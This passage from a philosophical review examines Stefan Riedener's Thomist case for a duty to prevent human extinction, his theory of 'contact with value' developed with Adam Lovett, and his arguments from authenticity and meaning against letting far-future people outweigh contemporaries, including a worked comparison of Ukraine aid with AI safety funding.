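Riedener replies that good intentions don't permit everything. For example, they don't permit speeding over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a faculty meeting. Aquinas says that someone who kills by accident without having taken "due care" is in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide. Aquinas also asks whether the good you're aiming at is in proportion to the harm, and whether you could achieve it without the harm. Riedener thinks we clearly fail this test at present, because we could make dangerous technologies safer while losing little of their benefit.

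Riedener has to correct Aquinas here. By a "foreseen" effect Aquinas seems to mean one that is certain to follow, and he says that consequences which seldom follow don't make an act worse. Nobody is certain that AI, for example, will cause our extinction. Riedener answers that it's wrong to throw stones off a cliff even if they kill someone below in only 5 percent of cases, and that we should read the doctrine in terms of expected value or something like it. The example is convincing, but he is now going beyond what Aquinas held. The correction also lets a technology's benefits count in its favour. If the technology could be made safer only by giving up most of those benefits, the test might permit the risk.

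### Distance and the duty not to harm

Aquinas says we should love those closer to us more than others, which might allow Christians to attend to today's poverty and disasters and leave extinction for later. Miller (2021), in *80,000 Hours for the Common Good*, a Thomist assessment of effective altruism, notes that even in almsgiving Aquinas ranks closeness below need. Riedener goes further. He thinks partiality belongs to charity, and that reducing the risk of extinction isn't charity but a way of making sure we don't do something terrible. Other things being equal, doing what will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as doing what will kill someone in a month.

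He therefore calls it a perfect negative duty. An imperfect positive duty, such as helping the poor, leaves you some choice about when and how much to do. You can't make up for breaking a perfect duty by being generous elsewhere, just as you can't offset a killing with donations. Riedener concludes that Christians have reason to reduce the risk even if this leaves considerably less for traditional charity.

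Thomists generally mustn't kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk of extinction, whereas a utilitarian should presumably kill an innocent scientist if that would lower the risk enough. Riedener doesn't think this restriction makes much practical difference, since the most obvious measures are research and global policies for peace, sustainability and AI safety.

In the same volume, Jakub Synowiec asks whether far-future people are among the neighbours Christians must love. The editors summarise his answer as no. *Book Review*, a review of the volume on a Christian economists' website, reports that Synowiec thinks we can still act as neighbours to them by preventing human-caused extinction. Riedener doesn't have to settle this, because he doesn't base the duty on love of neighbour.

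### Whose duty?

His argument is weakest where he moves from humanity's duty to what people should do now. The agent that would fail by going extinct is the whole species throughout its history, but only the present generation can act today. Riedener says that humanity acts "in the form of the present generation", but he also makes a more modest claim, that each generation must avoid causing extinction. This claim is easier to accept because it doesn't make anyone answerable for the entire species, but it also requires less. It obliges us to control the dangers we create, including those that take effect much later, but not the dangers that people in 2300 will create for themselves.

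It's also unclear whether funding research can fall under a duty not to harm, because you can usually satisfy such a duty by refraining from harmful acts. Riedener can answer that a driver who checks her brakes isn't being charitable, because she may only drive if she takes such precautions. Safety research is like checking the brakes if the driver is humanity as a whole, or a government or company developing a dangerous technology.

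This argument doesn't fit a nurse who has no part in creating the risks. If she donates to safety research, she seems to be paying to reduce a danger that other people created. Her donation is then charity, and she may weigh it against disaster relief. Riedener could say that she has a share in what humanity does, but he would have to explain how a collective duty is divided among individuals, a question he set aside at the start. Even so, he says that Christians have strong reasons to give their money to reducing existential risk rather than to causes such as disaster relief.

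Natural risks such as asteroids pose a further difficulty. Riedener lists asteroid defences among the useful measures and thinks that letting a natural disaster wipe us out would be a large moral failure, though perhaps a less grave one than destroying ourselves. A duty not to harm can't explain this, because no one causes a natural disaster. The natural-law duty to preserve the species might explain it, but that is a positive duty, which requires people to act rather than just refrain from harm.

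### Without the Christian God

Riedener asks only what follows "on roughly Thomist premises" and does not say that he accepts them. He thinks that non-religious people can reach similar conclusions if they regard humanity as immensely valuable but also fallible and fragile.

In the working paper he makes this point in general terms, and in the published chapter he adds an argument from Immanuel Kant. Kant holds that among material creatures only human beings are ends in themselves, and that we have a duty to develop our natural capacities. On this view, if we wiped ourselves out through carelessness, we would fail to respect our own dignity, whereas Aquinas would say we failed to respect God. But Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends most obviously protects people who exist, so it is a clearer objection to killing the last generation than to there being no further ones.

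The PhilPapers record for the chapter lists one work that cites it, an essay on longtermist political philosophy by Andreas Schmidt and Jacob Barrett.

Riedener names AI as one possible cause of extinction and AI safety as one permissible remedy. He also leaves open a question about what would follow if we turned ourselves into a non-human AI and left humankind behind. He asks whether we'd have failed to preserve our species or fulfilled our end by perfecting our ingenuity, and whether the universe would have lost its most valuable part or gained a more perfect form of reason. His arguments seem to support different answers. The natural-law argument is about preserving the species, which would be gone. But Aquinas locates God's image in the intellect, so if the AI really had an intellect, what Aquinas valued most in us might survive.

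## Personal ties and the weight owed to far-future people

Riedener holds that, on Thomist premises, causing a death in a thousand years is as wrong as causing one next month. But he himself argues that we have reasons to care less about people in the very distant future than about people alive now. He draws here on a theory he developed with Adam Lovett about our ties to particular good and bad things, which they call contact with value.

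### Contact with value

In *The good life as the life in touch with the good*, Lovett and Riedener (2024) assume that some things are good or bad in themselves and not only for someone, such as a painting's beauty or the destruction of an ecosystem. You're in contact with such a value if something in your life manifests it, or if the value manifests something about you. They explain "manifest" in terms of dispositions. Petrol is disposed to burn when you light it, so the fire manifests its flammability. If you burn down a house and go to prison, your imprisonment is an effect of the flammability but doesn't manifest it, because petrol isn't disposed to cause imprisonment.

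A painting's beauty explains why the painting is disposed to please people who look at it, though beauty may not itself be a disposition. Lovett and Riedener therefore count the viewers' pleasure as a manifestation of the beauty. The painter is also in contact with the beauty, because her sense of colour is manifest in it.

A merely causal link to something valuable isn't enough for contact with its value. Suppose someone in ancient Rome causes a chariot accident, two people who give first aid fall in love, and Leonardo da Vinci is their distant descendant. Without the accident there would be no *Last Supper*, but the painting's beauty does nothing for the person who caused the accident. Contact also comes in degrees. If you wrote a play and acted the lead, you're in closer contact with its value than if you were second understudy for a minor part.

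Lovett and Riedener use this relation to explain welfare, or what makes your life go well for you. They multiply how good each thing you're in contact with is by how close the contact is, add up the results, and subtract the corresponding sum for bad things. A weekend's hiking with a friend is good for you because your friend's empathy is manifest in your contentment, and your perseverance is manifest in your finishing the route. They prefer this account to a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge because a list doesn't explain why these things belong together or how much each is worth.

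A soldier who throws himself on a grenade seems to be a counterexample to this account. He gives his comrades the rest of their lives, so the account implies that his sacrifice is very good for him, which is hard to believe. Lovett and Riedener reply that his dispositions are manifest in his comrades' surviving the next ten minutes, but not centrally in the careers and families that later make their survival so valuable.

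### From welfare to duties and friends

In *Commonsense morality and contact with value*, Lovett and Riedener (2024) apply the idea to moral duties through two principles. The reactive principle is that contact with a value strengthens the reasons that value gives you. The proactive principle is that you have reason to get into contact with good things and avoid contact with bad ones.

If you turn right without checking your mirror and break a cyclist's leg, your carelessness is manifest in the injury, so you have a stronger reason to help this cyclist than one whom somebody else knocked over. You should pay the medical bills, but you have no special reason to pay for the cyclist's couples therapy, because you had nothing to do with the marriage troubles. Lovett and Riedener explain gratitude and promises with the same principle. They use the proactive principle to explain the doctrine of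 double effect. They argue that intending a harm partly consists in being disposed to bring it about, so an intended harm manifests more of you than one you merely foresee.

One objection is that nobody is in closer contact with your welfare than you are, so the theory seems to require selfishness. They reply that the theory explains why you may often favour yourself but doesn't require you to, because a benefit you decline is less good, impersonally, than one you accept. This reply allows for generosity, but only by relying on a claim about consent that isn't part of either principle.

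The third paper, *Touching the Good* (Lovett and Riedener, 2025), is about special relationships. It holds that contact with a value is what makes something personally significant to you, which is why you should care more about your own friends, keepsakes and projects than about other people's. The cyclist example shows why friendship is hard to explain this way. You owe the cyclist help only with the leg, but you should help a friend with her leg *and* her marriage, even if you had no part in either trouble. The account of gratitude suggests an answer. Benevolent people deserve good things, so contact with your friend's benevolence strengthens your reason to want her whole life to go well. That seems right for kind friends, but less so for an old friend who has turned bitter but whom you'd still drive to hospital.

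Lovett and Riedener think that contact also explains why we care less about things that are distant in time. But their 2019 paper on proportion in caring suggests a reason to care less about the present. If a thing's importance depends on its share of all value, and future value counts towards the total, then the more good lives are still to come, the less it's fitting to care about anything happening now.

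### The case for putting the far future first

Riedener sets out his objections to longtermism in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* (2025), his chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*. He uploaded the manuscript to an online archive in 2023, so he had worked out this criticism before the 2024 interview about effective altruism. He wrote the chapter partly as a guest of the Global Priorities Institute and especially thanks Hilary Greaves, who had made the case for strong longtermism with William MacAskill.

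Riedener begins with a choice for the United States. It could help Ukraine defend itself and take in refugees, or it could slightly lower the risk of an AI getting out of control by investing in AI safety. The standard argument for putting the far future first has four premises:

1. The long-term future concerns an enormous number of people, say a septillion (10²⁴).
2. These people should matter to us as much as our contemporaries do.
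3. We can affect whether they exist and how well they live.
4. If we can expect to affect billions or quadrillions of people, we ought to do so, and this outweighs nearly everything else, including promises and even the duty not to harm.

Even a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting them all is then worth a great deal:

10²⁴ people × 10⁻⁹ = 10¹⁵ people

That is a quadrillion people in expectation, and the 43 million Ukrainians hardly count by comparison. So presumably the US ought to invest in AI safety. Riedener rejects the second premise and grants the others for the sake of argument. He does not object to the weaker view that the long-term future should be a key priority, depending on what "key priority" means.

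In a footnote, Riedener compares US aid to Ukraine with worldwide spending on existential risk from AI. The aid had reached $68 billion, and the White House had asked for another $37.7 billion. He puts spending on AI risk at $10 to $50 million a year, citing Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. These figures are old, and his date for the aid total, December 2023, must be a mistake, since he had uploaded the manuscript before then.

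### Why discounting and kinship don't help

The simplest way to resist the second premise is to say that goods matter less the later they come. If goods in any year are 99.99 percent as important as goods a year earlier, our interests are more than 10⁴³ times as important as those of people in a million years, which would defeat the argument. But Riedener finds it implausible that time matters in itself. In his example, if the universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you'd have no less reason to buy your partner a present for a birthday "tomorrow".

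Andreas Mogensen has suggested that the present generation as a whole is less closely related to later generations the further off they are, and so may care less about them. Riedener has doubts about kinship between whole generations, but his main objection is that it doesn't reduce our concern enough. Your descendants can never be less closely related to you than a complete stranger is, and we should care a good deal about strangers. Helping a quadrillion unrelated people alive today would outweigh almost anything else. Riedener needs a reason to care less about far-future people than about strangers living now. Friendship, gratitude and compensation don't provide one either, since they give us reasons to do more for some people than for strangers.

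He finds two such reasons, and both depend on assumptions he calls controversial. The first assumption is an objective list theory of welfare, on which a life is good at least partly because it contains things such as friendships, achievements and virtues, and not simply because it is pleasant or satisfies desires. The second is that far-future lives will be radically unlike ours in ways we can't foresee. He imagines people who sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around the audience, or who merge with one another as the highest form of friendship. Longtermists can hardly object to this second assumption, since writers such as Ord and MacAskill stress that the future may hold goods we can't imagine.

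### Authenticity

Riedener discusses Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne who took up Zen through a former partner. She admits to herself that meditation bores her and that she doesn't really understand the philosophy, whereas she feels at home in her modern dance classes. Something is wrong with her life even if Zen is as valuable as she tells her students. Riedener thinks the problem is that she acts on a value she doesn't appreciate, since appreciating it would require her to care about it for the right reasons. Similarly, someone who has lost their sense of taste to COVID can praise a pumpkin soup but can't appreciate how good it is.

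Riedener thinks we're in Leah's position, or a worse one, when we act for the sake of far-future people. Leah at least knows what she is promoting, whereas we can only want these people's lives to go well, whatever that will turn out to consist in. When you give to Oxfam, you don't know exactly whom you'll help or how, but you know roughly what makes a present-day life good, and you can care about those things directly. Riedener accepts that we have some reason to promote welfare in the abstract, but he thinks it is weaker because acting on it is inauthentic.

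You might reply that we can care about friendship or art in general, whatever form they take in a million years. Riedener answers that if you love Frida Kahlo's paintings but find Schoenberg's music unnerving, it would be inauthentic to promote his music because it is also art. That is plausible for art but less so for friendship, since you can be sincerely glad that a colleague has close friends even if you dislike those friends.

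Pain is a harder case for Riedener. He concedes that if pleasure were all that mattered, we could care authentically about pleasure in the far future. But an objective list can include pleasure and the absence of pain, and Lovett and Riedener count pain among the things that generally make a life worse. If people in a million years can still be in agony, we understand well enough why that would be bad for them. If there were a quadrillion of them, this part of their welfare would be an enormous concern on its own.

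Riedener considers a related worry about his second assumption. Even a one-in-ten-thousand chance that our descendants will live much as we do leaves 10¹¹ people like us in expectation. He replies that a way of life is very unlikely to last for hundreds of thousands of years, so the real probability may be too low for this argument to work. He adds that longtermists who made the argument would give up their usual picture of the future, and that it wouldn't affect his other reason.

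### Meaning

That other reason concerns how we bring about good. Egan donates sperm in Buenos Aires. Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, alone and with great devotion, encouraging her love of the accordion and helping her through crises with friends. Imani has a very good life. When she finds Egan fifty years later, he is delighted and says that her life gives as much meaning to his as it does to Djamila's.

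Egan seems to be wrong, and Riedener asks why. Both he and Djamila helped cause Imani's life, and with good data on the sperm bank's children, he could have predicted that it would go well. Djamila had more influence on Imani, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. If Egan had also happened to hail a taxi that would otherwise have run Imani over, and had once fired an employee who went on to give her the job of her life, he would have affected her deeply, but by accident. Riedener concludes that promoting good things makes your life meaningful to the extent that their value, or what makes them valuable, is a manifestation of you as a person. Imani's virtues and friendships manifest Djamila's care and values, but hardly anything of Egan beyond a general wish for happy people to exist.

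Someone who funds AI safety for the sake of people in a million years is in Egan's position. The funder's forethought may be manifest in those lives to a tiny degree, but how good the lives are will also depend on countless later events that the funder can neither foresee nor control. Riedener compares the funder to a Neanderthal who tries to find as much meaning in our enjoyment of classical music as in the warmth they gave their own children.

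The contrast with people alive now is less sharp than Riedener needs. If the soldier on the grenade isn't centrally manifest in his comrades' later careers and families, an Oxfam donor who saves a child from malaria isn't centrally manifest in most of what makes that child's life good. He grants that much of what follows from a donation is accidental, and says only that the donor is much more manifest in it than in far-future lives. This is probably true, but a difference in degree doesn't obviously support a priority that no number of people can outweigh.

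### Self-indulgence and sheer numbers

Riedener argues that authenticity and meaning at least limit what morality can demand, even when other people's lives are at stake, because morality can't require you to ignore everything you actually care about. He also denies that they have to be self-centred, though they sound like concerns about yourself. For example, Kaya, a gifted Eritrean politician, wants to improve her country's schools, but she could do slightly more good by working as a consultant and donating her earnings to improve Chinese factory farms. If she stays in politics, she may do it for Eritrean girls who need schooling, without thinking about the meaning of her own life.

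But the longtermist is talking about far more good. Even if we count far-future people a hundred thousand times less than contemporaries, a quadrillion of them count as much as ten billion people today. Riedener accepts that no fixed discount will solve this, since we can always imagine a larger future. He proposes instead that in some contexts our contemporaries have lexical priority, meaning that no number of far-future people can outweigh them.

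He limits this priority by looking at whole lives. Most people never act for the far future, and they could do a good deal more for it without making their lives inauthentic or meaningless. But if Kaya chose her job, her politics and even whether to keep her word by their effects in a million years, she'd be alienated from nearly everything she can value or directly influence. Riedener thinks morality can't demand such a life, and that it isn't the life she has most reason to live. He admits it's difficult to say where between these extremes the priority begins. The proposal gives little guidance on single choices, because one more donation to the far future never turns a good life into an alienated one.

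It's also unclear how this applies to the United States, which has no life of its own to make meaningful. *Longtermism, authenticity, and where the burden should fall*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts both of Riedener's concerns, without naming him, as limits on what longtermism can ask of individuals. But it argues that institutions such as governments and foundations can optimise for the far future without alienation, and should therefore carry the heaviest duties. If so, Riedener's argument works for Kaya but not for his main example. He could answer that a government acts for its citizens, and that supporting its policies is part of how they live. The essay also suggests that individuals treat longtermist work as moral exploration. That might make the work more interesting, but it wouldn't bring them closer to the people it should help.

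Finally, many people find few things more meaningful than protecting humanity's future. Riedener thinks this view has some merit. For example, we may be able to care authentically about humanity flourishing as a species, and that value may not reduce to the welfare of individuals. But he sees no reason why it should dominate every nearer concern, since the far future seemed so important because of the number of people in it.

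### What he concludes, and the risk to people alive now

Riedener concludes that we should plausibly take the far future much more seriously than we do, and that the US should plausibly "ramp up investments in AI safety". But he thinks that in many situations we ought to act for the sake of our contemporaries, even if longtermist actions would do more good in expectation. It therefore seems right to him for the US to make helping Ukraine *one* of its priorities now, simply for the Ukrainians' sake. He doesn't say that Ukraine should come before AI safety.

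The AI in his example could kill people alive today if it went out of control, so the choice is not only between present and future people. He counts everyone living now or in roughly the next couple of hundred years as contemporaries. We understand what these people would lose, so the argument from authenticity gives us no reason to discount their deaths. The argument from meaning also has little force here. An engineer who finds and fixes a dangerous flaw is manifest in the survival of people alive today at least as much as an Oxfam donor is. Riedener says that fairly directly saving quadrillions of contemporaries would outweigh almost anything else.

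In his chapter on Aquinas, Riedener calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a billion lives if we count the whole future. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, it's worth 80. A reduction of one full percentage point would be worth 80 million, nearly twice the number of Ukrainians in his example. So his argument is a serious objection to letting minuscule reductions in risk override everything else, and to neglecting people today for projects that would help nobody for thousands of years. But it doesn't count against spending heavily on AI safety if a disaster is fairly likely within two centuries and the money would make it noticeably less likely, though he doesn't estimate either of these in the chapter.
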